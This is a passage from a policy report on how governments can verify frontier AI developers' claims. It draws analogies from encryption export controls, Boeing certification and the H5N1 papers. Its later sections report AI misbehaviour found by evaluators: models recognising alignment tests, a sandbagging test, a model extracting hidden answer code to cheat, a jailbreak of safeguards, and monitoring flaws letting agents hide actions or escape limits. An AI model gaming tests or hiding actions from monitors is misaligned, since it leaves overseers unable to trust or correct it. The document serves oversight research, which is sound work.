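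The summit did not produce a scheme. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, and that Canada supported it but no binding agreement followed. Three months later, even American companies were struggling to understand their government's trusted-partner programme, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. A foreign company that wanted to apply would have had at least as much trouble.

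### What the EU can demand by law

The EU has legal powers over AI developers, so it does not have to rely only on their goodwill. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, against developers of general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents and information, and evaluate models itself or through independent experts. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

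RUSI contrasts these powers, which are set out in a published law, with the American review, whose threshold is classified. A company can read the AI Act and challenge a decision in court. But RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. They have more reason to be open with AISI, which cannot fine them for what it finds. The EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term, so the two sides can still argue about how much is enough.

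The Commission's strongest penalty, banning a model from Europe, is of little use to a government that wants more access. Threatening a ban would not have helped ENISA get Mythos. The AI Act's duties apply to models that developers place on the EU market, so the Commission probably has much less power over a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released only to American organisations. And if the US government forbade an export that the EU demanded, the company would have to break one's law to obey the other's. Under the June directive, disobeying the US government carried criminal penalties.

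So far, European officials have gained access to frontier models more through cooperation than compulsion. The Commission credited "constructive engagement" for ENISA's access to Mythos 5, and Bloomberg's account of the negotiations mentions no formal demand under the AI Act. Most of those talks took place before the Commission could use its new powers. The powers could matter more when a company wants to sell a model to Europeans but won't explain its safeguards.

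### Will customers turn to other suppliers?

Many people predicted after June that foreign customers would leave American AI. Ferren, a former Defense Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that allies won't adopt American models if Washington keeps cutting off access without warning. He also blames Anthropic. Fable 5 had secretly limited its answers to users suspected of trying to copy its technology, and Anthropic apologised for this on 11 June, the day before the directive. Foreign buyers therefore had reasons to doubt both Anthropic and the US government.

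European politicians called for faster work on European models. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building its technology on access that a foreign government could cut off overnight, according to Reuters, as cited in Mail.ru's *Запрет США на доступ к Anthropic вызвал тревогу в Европе и Канаде*. RUSI expects developing countries to seek alternatives too if access becomes a matter of American national security. Some of the people making these arguments had wanted more domestic technology for years, so their statements are weak evidence of what customers will do.

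There is some evidence of new programmes. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model around the time of the directive. The Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent review of the risk of losing access to the newest models. The French company Mistral was in talks to raise €3 billion at a valuation of €20 billion. The European Commission announced a package to expand European computing and open-source AI.

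The June directive is unlikely to have caused all of this. The Commission had already announced its package by mid-June, and such proposals take months to write. Latin America's Latam-GPT, which RUSI gives as an example of a regional model, dates from February. These projects show that governments were worried about dependence before the directive. The directive probably strengthened their case for spending money to reduce it.

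Evidence that users have actually switched away from American models is much weaker. RUSI reports that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that Qwen is the most downloaded family on Hugging Face. This shows that Chinese models have many foreign users, but not that those users left American ones. Download rankings also exclude Claude and OpenAI's main commercial models, which nobody can download. Better evidence would be cancelled contracts, or a fall in American companies' share of foreign AI spending after June.

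The EU and Britain kept asking for American models after June, which suggests they had no equal substitute for the most demanding security work. An ordinary business has more alternatives but may still have good reasons to keep using an American model. Suppose the model is worth 100 a year more to the business than the best alternative, and losing it suddenly would cost 400. Switching pays only if the chance of losing it in a given year is above 25%. If the business could keep a second model ready for 20 a year, and this reduced the cost of a sudden loss to 100, the backup would pay once that chance was above about 7%. Buyers who distrust Washington may therefore add a supplier long before they drop the American one.

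A promise from the American company offers weaker protection. After President Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs in 2025, Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. This promise would be more reassuring if courts worked faster. Anthropic shut down Fable within hours of receiving Lutnick's letter, and a lawsuit filed that night would not have kept the model online unless a judge had suspended the order immediately.

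### Are some capabilities too dangerous to share?

Washington had reasons to restrict Mythos, even if it handled its allies badly. The model could be stolen through a single careless partner, and Ferren mentions reports that unauthorised people had already used restricted models. Some Europeans were sympathetic. Uljan Sharka, who runs the European AI company Domyn, told Politico that officials had been "pushed and forced to take action" by the way Anthropic advertised its models' hacking abilities.

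This argument supports limits on who may use a model, but nationality is a crude way to set them. The June directive excluded British government scientists with years of experience testing such models, but its terms would have let any American citizen use Fable. The Commission accepted that security was a shared problem but said the measures should not discriminate against partners. It would have been reasonable to require ENISA to prove that its computers were secure before it received Mythos, and to require the same of an American bank.

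Ferren argues that AI helps defenders more than attackers if enough defenders have it, so governments should let defenders have it even if some criminals get it too. This seems right for organisations that can repair software quickly. It is less convincing for those that take three months to install a patch, because finding flaws faster could leave them with more known weaknesses. Ferren also points out that American military bases in Japan depend on local power, water and communications, so weak foreign networks can endanger the United States.

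Restrictions also lose value as other models catch up. In June, Ferren cited estimates that China's best models were three to eight months behind America's. If the same lag applies to hacking, China would have matched Mythos Preview between July and December 2026. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced the preview. With a three-month lag, attackers could have had a similar tool two months before ENISA started testing, and many European companies would have needed another three months to install the patches. Europeans got some protection earlier because Glasswing partners could fix flaws in web browsers used worldwide.

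The estimates are uncertain. RUSI notes that people often repeat such figures although they are hard to prove, and a model can match another on general tests but be worse at hacking. It also says that some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are close to the best closed models on cyber benchmarks, but closed models are still better at the hardest work of turning flaws into attacks. Kimi K2.7's success with the easy flaws in Amazon's report is consistent with this.

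Attackers also don't always need the best model. In late 2025, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model, with software the group had built around it, to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Keeping Mythos from foreigners would not stop a similar attack with an older model, though it could delay attacks that require the newest abilities.

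Each abrupt restriction on an American model gives foreign customers another reason to choose open-weight models. If they switch, the US government will have less control over what they can do with AI. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, which makes it attractive both to a hospital that cannot risk a sudden shutdown and to criminals.

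## What do encryption, aviation and virus research show about release under distrust?

The US government restricted useful but dangerous technology long before 2026. In the 1990s it limited exports of encryption software. In 2011 it asked two scientific journals to leave details out of papers about a modified flu virus, and in 2019 it stopped letting Boeing certify newly built 737 MAX airliners. It later loosened or dropped all three restrictions. In the encryption and virus cases, officials mostly believed what the makers said about their work but worried about who else would get it. In Boeing's case they doubted the maker, and with frontier models they have both worries.

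### Encryption: a public limit with secret reasons

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. US officials feared that foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers would use American products to hide messages from intelligence agencies. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose some of their ability to intercept messages. Export controls could delay that loss. They also gave the government a detailed look at new products, because companies had to ask permission to sell abroad.

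Companies therefore had to explain their products to the government, while the government kept its own evidence secret. Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, ordered that export controls apply even when customers could buy comparable products from other countries. The order also kept facts about those foreign products from the public and the courts, on the ground that disclosing them would reveal classified information.

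The main public limit was key length. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and an eavesdropper with a fast enough computer can try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a computer that needed one hour to try every 40-bit key would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key.

Under a 1992 agreement with a software trade group, mass-market products with 40-bit keys were easier to export. To prove that its product qualified, a company could take a test that hardly relied on its honesty. The State Department sent the company test data and a random key, the company encrypted the data, and officials compared the result with the correct answer.

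The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control* (1996) moved most civilian encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could qualify for a seven-day review. A company could also export products with 56-bit keys if it promised to develop or sell "recoverable" encryption, which officials with legal authority could read without the user's knowledge, but it had to show progress every six months to renew this permission. Officials decided most other applications case by case. Anthropic accepted a bargain similar to the 56-bit one in June 2026, when it got its models back in return for promises of future cooperation, though the encryption companies at least had written milestones to meet.

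### Bernstein and the relaxation of the rules

The public limit did little to help people whose work fell outside it, such as Daniel Bernstein. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program that filled less than four printed pages, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Snuffle could not encrypt anything by itself because Bernstein had left out a necessary part, a hash function, which turns any input into a short output of fixed size. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this was absurd and wanted to show how easily someone could build encryption from a hash function.

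He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish. Officials replied that he would need one for the program, his instructions in English and his academic paper. They changed their minds about the paper in June 1995, after he sued.

In May 1999, two of the three appeals judges ruled for Bernstein. They held that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable text of a program, to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. They also held that the government could not make cryptographers get a licence under rules that let officials refuse whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. Officials had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the president, but the president had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. The judges found that some cryptographers had begun to censor themselves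 for fear of harming their future applications.

The majority called its holding narrow and accepted that much software expresses nothing. Judge Nelson, who dissented, thought encryption code was mainly a tool. He argued that most people want it to protect their messages, not to read it. He also pointed out that the rules didn't restrict printed code, which suggested that officials wanted to control working software rather than ideas. The majority replied that a text doesn't lose its protection just because a computer can also use it.

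On 30 September 1999 the court withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Two weeks earlier, the administration had announced much looser rules. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put them into effect in January. After a technical review, companies could sell encryption with keys of any length to most foreign customers other than governments. An exporter could go ahead 30 days after submitting a complete request unless officials told it otherwise. Anyone who published source code for free use needed only to send the government a copy or its internet address.

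The court's ruling may have pushed the administration towards this change, but competition probably mattered too. In the January rule, the administration mentioned companies' concern that the European Union would let encryption move freely among its members and some other countries, and promised that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage. In October, another rule (Federal Register, 2000) dropped the 30-day wait for the EU and eight other countries.

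The restrictions did real harm, though it is hard to add up. Foreign customers got weaker American products, and academics spent years finding out what they could publish. Companies told the National Research Council that they had a strong incentive not to voice complaints because they were at the regulators' mercy. The Ninth Circuit majority said that secure encryption could restore some of the privacy people had lost as they came to rely on electronic communication. The main benefit was whatever intelligence the agencies collected in the meantime, which outsiders can't measure.

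The records mostly support De Mooy's view that public thresholds can coexist with secret assessment methods. People may have inferred from the 40-bit limit that the NSA could break 40-bit codes, but they couldn't tell from it how. However, the detailed conditions for 40-bit products first appeared in a State Department newsletter, and officials could change them without public comment. Above the limit, companies often had only officials' discretion to rely on.

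A public threshold for AI would therefore be most useful to developers whose models fall below it. Developers above it would also need deadlines and reasons. The current US framework may provide these, but outsiders can't see whether it does. The January 2000 rule is a useful precedent because its 30-day default resembles the time limit De Mooy wants for AI reviews. Officials could suspend the default if a company withheld information they had asked for, so it did not force them to approve a product they had not been able to examine.

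### Boeing: returning trust in steps

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets some manufacturers do part of its certification work. At Boeing, a unit that represents the FAA does this work and is supposed to be independent of the rest of the company, according to FAA (2026). Delegation frees government inspectors for other tasks, but it also means the FAA relies on people inside a company to judge that company's own aircraft.

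A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had known something important about flight-control software that played a part in both crashes, and its regulator, the FAA, had not. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

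In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of poor production quality. The certificate is the last step in production and confirms that an aircraft is safe to operate. Airways explains that each certificate covers a single aircraft and does not approve the design.

This distinction matters because the MAX crashes involved a faulty design. An inspector who checks each new aircraft against the approved design will pass any that match it, even if the design is faulty. Taking over the certificates gave the FAA a closer look at how Boeing built the MAX, but it could not by itself have prevented the deception about the software. The remedy suited the 787's problem much better. The FAA continued to rely on Boeing for other work, and in May 2025 it renewed the company's general authorisation for three years.

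In January 2024 a door panel failed on a 737 MAX in flight. The FAA limited monthly production of the MAX while its inspectors watched the assembly work, according to American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s*.

The FAA then let Boeing resume issuing certificates in two steps. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks for some MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2025). Over the next eight months, the agency found that production quality was similar in Boeing's weeks and its own, so from 20 July 2026 it let Boeing issue certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft. For the MAX, the whole process took about seven years.

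Alternating weeks were a good way to test Boeing's unit. If the unit had been overlooking faults that FAA inspectors would have caught, the two sets of findings should have differed. But Boeing knew whose week it was, and the FAA had extra inspectors on the production line throughout. The results are therefore better evidence of how Boeing behaves under close supervision than of how it would behave without it.

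A comparison like this can also miss rare faults. If one aircraft in 1,000 has a dangerous fault and Boeing certifies 150 aircraft in its weeks, the chance that any of them has the fault is only about 14%, so a careless certifier would probably look as good as a careful one.

The worst result of misplaced trust was that people died. Withdrawing the trust also had drawbacks, because government inspectors had to spend years issuing certificates when they could have been looking for problems earlier in production. The separate limit on production held back a model for which Boeing now has more than 4,800 unfilled orders.

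Still, the FAA showed that a regulator can withdraw part of a company's authority while keeping the product on the market, then return some of that authority to collect evidence on whether to return the rest. The Commerce Department did much less of this with Anthropic. It let selected organisations use Mythos 5 for four days before it lifted the controls on both models, and it published no measure of whether Anthropic had earned the change. For AI, officials could improve on the FAA's system of alternating weeks by having the company and the government test the same model separately and then compare results.

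### The flu papers: a restriction without a way to share

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and doesn't spread easily between them. Ron Fouchier, in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, in Wisconsin, made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread among humans. The two researchers submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature* in October 2011, according to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, 2012), a group of independent experts that advises the US government.

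The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research, but the board reviewed it only after the scientists had written it up. The board feared that someone would use the papers to build a virus that could cause a pandemic. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) announced on 20 December that the board had recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let people repeat the experiments. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed and passed this on as a request, which the authors and editors could refuse.

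Officials also said they were working on a secure way to share the details with people who had a legitimate need for them. This would have been a restricted release, with health authorities and flu researchers as the trusted partners.

Three months later the board changed its mind. In February 2012 the two scientists had presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting, and they then revised their papers to clarify the results. The organization had already advised full publication, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific clarifications.

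The majority reasoned that the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also thought that knowing about the mutations might help health officials recognise threatening strains in birds and other animals, and that secrecy could damage cooperation with other countries. The six dissenters, however, thought the viruses in Fouchier's paper seemed to be both transmissible and as dangerous as the original strain, so someone could soon misuse the paper. They also doubted that existing surveillance was good enough to benefit much from the information.

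*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012) reports that the government accepted the majority's advice. But the Dutch government still wanted Fouchier to get an export licence before he published. He said he would never apply for one and did not want to "create a precedent", according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He soon gave way, and CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported in late April that he had his licence. *Science* published the paper in June, eight months after he submitted it, though ordinary scientific review would have taken some of that time.

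A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013. An appeals court annulled that ruling in 2015 because Fouchier had already applied for and received a licence, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The appeals court therefore left open whether the government could require a licence for a scientific paper. Like the officials who withdrew Fable 5, the Dutch government had used export law to control something its creators meant to offer to the public both at home and abroad.

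The majority's main argument for dropping the first recommendation was that the revised papers were less dangerous and more useful than it had thought. The spread of knowledge also played some part, as the board noted that both teams had used well-known techniques and that other laboratories would probably try similar experiments. But the six members who still considered Fouchier's paper dangerous wanted to withhold it, which would have made little sense if they had thought the knowledge had already spread.

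The record better supports a narrower lesson, that restriction is hard when the work is finished and nobody has prepared a way to share it selectively. In March 2012 the board was still calling for a secure system for sharing sensitive research and said that many of the unsolved problems were legal. Without such a system, keeping the details from criminals also meant keeping them from health officials who might need them. The government responded partly by checking research earlier. A policy introduced that month required federal agencies to review the risks of the research they fund on 15 pathogens and toxins, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

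Encryption is a better example of trying to restrict knowledge that has spread. Clinton's order kept the controls whether or not foreign companies sold similar products, and the main relaxation came three years later. So a government can keep restricting a technology that other countries already have, but the restriction achieves less.

### How AI differs

Officials had far more time in the earlier cases than they have with AI. They took eight years to go from the 40-bit agreement to allowing the sale of keys of any length, and the FAA took seven years to return Boeing's authority over the MAX. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between April and September 2026. A comparison as long as the FAA's would have included all three. Good results for the first might not apply to the third, whereas Boeing was building many copies of a few approved designs.

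Officials could also predict how faster computers would affect a key-length limit. Each added bit doubles the work of breaking a code, so they could calculate how much less time a faster machine would need to break a 40-bit one. There is no similar formula for predicting what a model will be able to do after another round of training.

AI companies can withdraw a hosted model, one that runs on machines the company controls. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours, whereas nobody could have recalled Snuffle or the flu papers once they were public. Being able to withdraw a model makes a mistaken release less harmful and weakens the argument for a long review beforehand. Regulators can similarly ground an airliner after a crash. But plane crashes are widely reported, while a criminal who uses a model to prepare an attack will try to keep it secret, so officials may not know that they need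 to act.

A company that hosts its model can also offer selective access, which the flu board could not. If the company publishes the weights or someone steals them, the flu papers are the closer comparison.

The lack of agreed safety tests is a more serious difference. The State Department knew the correct answer when it tested a 40-bit product, and FAA inspectors can compare a new aircraft with an approved design. Nobody has an equivalent standard for how dangerous a model is or how well its safeguards should work. A developer would therefore learn less from a published threshold than from the 40-bit limit, and a government that wanted to restore trust in steps would have trouble deciding when a company had earned the next step.

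Members of the flu board read the same paper and disagreed about whether it described a dangerous virus, much as Anthropic and US officials disagreed about Amazon's jailbreak report. But the board released its vote and both sides' arguments, so other scientists could judge them. Officials could do the same after restricting an AI model, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker. They could do this before anyone agrees on a test.

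## How can a government check a company's claims instead of trusting them?

A government can check a company's claim only if evidence could show it to be false. "We monitor our models carefully" is hard to disprove, but "We monitor every training run in which a model can use tools" is easy to disprove with the right records, and would have been false at OpenAI in July 2026. Different claims also need different checks, because testing a finished model reveals little about how the company protects it from theft, and reading the company's security rules doesn't show what the model can do.

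Much of the current work on this problem goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors published in April 2020. They wanted AI developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning statements precise enough for other people to test against evidence. They proposed producing that evidence through methods including outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, shared records of incidents and better measurement of the computing power that goes into a model. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by another large group led by Brundage, develops the proposal for outside audits in detail.

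### Testing a model before release

Pre-deployment testing checks claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in spring 2026, is a good example because the main steps of its test are public.

OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI two versions of GPT-5.5, one that represented the planned release and one that refused fewer hacking requests. According to OpenAI's system card, CAISI's experts found GPT-5.5 only marginally better than the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex at work such as finding software flaws and choosing targets. AISI found a larger improvement. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks at least once in five tries, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4.

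AISI also had GPT-5.5 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The model finished it in one of ten attempts, which neither of the two earlier models had managed. AISI concluded that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small, poorly defended business network by itself once inside. The simulation left out many defensive tools that real companies use, so a real attack would often be harder.

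With only ten attempts, AISI could easily have missed the ability, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. GPT-5.5's results were also still improving when it reached AISI's limit on how much text it could process in each attempt. The test therefore established only a minimum for the model's hacking ability.

AISI then tested the safeguards. Its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and according to The Decoder, it worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged, including long tasks for agents. OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards in response, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. OpenAI released the model to the public anyway. It said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak they had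 verified.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. This is a fair description of the last step, because the British government had no evidence of its own about the safeguards on the released model. The earlier test had shown that the model was dangerous enough to need good safeguards and that the first set was inadequate, and it probably led to better ones.

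A fairly modest remedy for this failure would be for the company to stop changing the safeguards some days before a launch and give the testers the exact version it plans to release. If a configuration problem uses up those days, the launch would have to wait. CAISI's second round of tests on GPT-5.6 gave American officials time for this kind of check while the public waited.

### When the model notices the test

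Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, looked for signs of this in GPT-5.5. In 22.1% of samples, the model wrote something suggesting it thought it was in a test of its alignment, compared with 17.3% and 11.7% for early versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

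Good results are hard to interpret when a model may have recognised the test. In one of Apollo's tests, the model had an incentive to score below 50% on purpose, a form of deception known as sandbagging. It scored 99.6%, which would normally count in its favour. But in 52% of those samples it showed signs of recognising the test, and sometimes it named the type of test. Apollo could not tell whether the model was honest or behaved well because it suspected it was being watched.

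A model can also spoil a test by cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither number reliable and based its judgment of the model partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so its evaluation was not fully independent of the company.

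METR was nevertheless reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model's bad behaviour in internal use and told METR about it, because OpenAI would then probably notice worse behaviour too. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It doesn't think a traditional test before release can distinguish a safer model from one that hides its faults better.

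The proposed remedies all require more access. Evaluators can compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work, which is less likely to resemble a test. They can search the training data for tasks that rewarded concealment. They can also study the model's internal calculations instead of relying on what it writes. After testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that alignment audits should not depend only on a model's chain of thought, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). None of these methods can yet prove that a model isn't hiding something, but a model would have to evade several of them at once.

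Tests can also cause the harm they are supposed to prevent. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a hacking test. A government that sends dangerous models to more testers therefore needs to check the testers' security.

### Auditing a whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that outside experts use confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with agreed standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the company as a whole, including its computers and how it makes decisions.

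The scope is this wide because an auditor's correct findings about one model may not hold for the whole company. The public model may be well protected while staff use a riskier one. A company may add a tool or loosen a filter after the audit. It may also have excellent protections on its public service but store the weights where an intruder can copy them and get the model without those protections. Even a perfect test of OpenAI's public models would not have revealed the gap in its internal monitoring before the Hugging Face attack.

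The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What a government could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system and some documents | The auditor found no glaring problem in this system | Practice may differ from the documents; the company may have undisclosed models |
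| 2, moderate | Months; several systems, training records, past incidents and staff interviews | The company ran the tests it reported and followed its own release procedure | Problems outside the auditor's sample; deliberate concealment |
| 3, high | Years; full access to models, decisions and safety-related messages | The company has no undisclosed major training runs, and most corner-cutting would come to light | Very sophisticated fraud, such as tampering with the monitoring |
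| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The company is complying even if it has tried hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

A government can use the levels to work out how much access it needs to answer a question. In June 2026, US officials wanted to know whether Amazon's jailbreak gave people access to Mythos-level hacking abilities. This concerned only one system, so a level 1 audit might have answered it. To learn whether Anthropic screened its Mythos partners properly, officials would have needed the records and interviews of level 2. Checking a company's claim that it has no secret, more powerful model requires level 3. The proposal suggests level 4 for agreements between rivals such as the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

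It recommends level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the leading ones. Some recent tests already meet level 1. In January 2026 the group expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year and level 3 possibly in early 2027, if large investments began soon. Level 4 was not yet feasible.

Short audits go out of date quickly, so the proposal would attach conditions to each conclusion. If a company changed its model significantly, the conclusion would lapse automatically. Auditors would study slow-changing areas such as management and safety culture once or twice a year, review each major release or incident when it happened, and use software to watch for daily changes. From level 2 upwards, they would also check that the model the public uses is the one they audited. These measures would deal with much of the problem of short test windows, though a company that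 updates its product every week might never have a current audit of everything.

### Who pays the auditor, and who checks the auditor?

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties and use standardised contracts, so that a company can't shop around for easy terms. Staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and an AI company. At level 2, auditors would need income from several sources, and at level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay them.

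The proposal estimates, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 at least $1 million, and levels 3 and 4 several million a year. These amounts are tiny for a company like OpenAI but not for the government's testers at CAISI, which has an estimated $15 million a year. Level 2 audits of six companies would cost at least $6 million, or 40% of that budget. The companies could instead pay into a common fund that a public body would use to hire and assign auditors. An auditor would then have less reason to please any one company.

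Private auditors would also ease the government's shortage of experts. A lead auditor could hire specialists in hacking, biology or management for one project, whereas a government office would struggle to employ them all permanently. But officials would still need enough knowledge to recognise a bad audit. The proposal recommends an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That body would need experts too, though fewer than the government would need to do every audit itself.

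Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and could gain from a larger market for audits. This is a good reason to ask people outside the industry to set the standards, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The standards need to be demanding, because otherwise an audit can only confirm that a company did what it had chosen to do.

### Evidence from the hardware

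An auditor who has seen every model on a company's list also has to check whether the list is complete. Training a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, so one way to check is to account for how the company used its chips. A company with 10,000 chips has 900,000 chip-days available over 90 days. If it can account for only 840,000, the missing 60,000 could be idle time and repairs, or 2,000 chips used for 30 days to train an undisclosed model.

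A dishonest company could write false records, so researchers are working on logs that reveal any later changes, chips that can confirm what software they ran, and "proof of training", mathematical evidence that a particular training run produced a particular model. At level 4 of *Frontier AI Auditing*, inspectors would also take some chips apart to look for tampering, and employees could earn a reward for reporting hidden computing.

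These methods are still too immature for a government to rely on. Their scope is also limited. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computers that OpenAI knew about, so complete records of OpenAI's chips would not have shown that anything was wrong.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with continuing access to its models and staff. The evaluator can check claims about internal use, monitoring and training that nobody can test through a public product. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI.

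OpenAI had already tried outside review on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found a flaw that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape their security limits and act with all the user's permissions.

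In three weeks inside the company, the evaluators thus learned things that no test of a public model could have shown. But while OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public had to wait until 22 October for a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, so officials were again relying on the company's word.

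The agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November are more ambitious. Their terms are known mainly from announcements by OpenAI and the evaluators, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
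- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can choose what to investigate within that run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. It will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish some findings.

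Apollo negotiated some useful protections. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions. However, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to and can withhold information for security, commercial or technical reasons. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

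These arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. They last weeks or months, cover subjects OpenAI agreed to, and don't let the evaluators access the company's internal messaging system. METR had proposed a broader survey, including an analysis of incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. As thezvi points out, none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is probably what a distrustful government would most want to know.

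Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired criticised the agreements as a retreat from the promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had seen outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their criticism. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so permanent access could still follow. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also plans further embedded work in the longer term.

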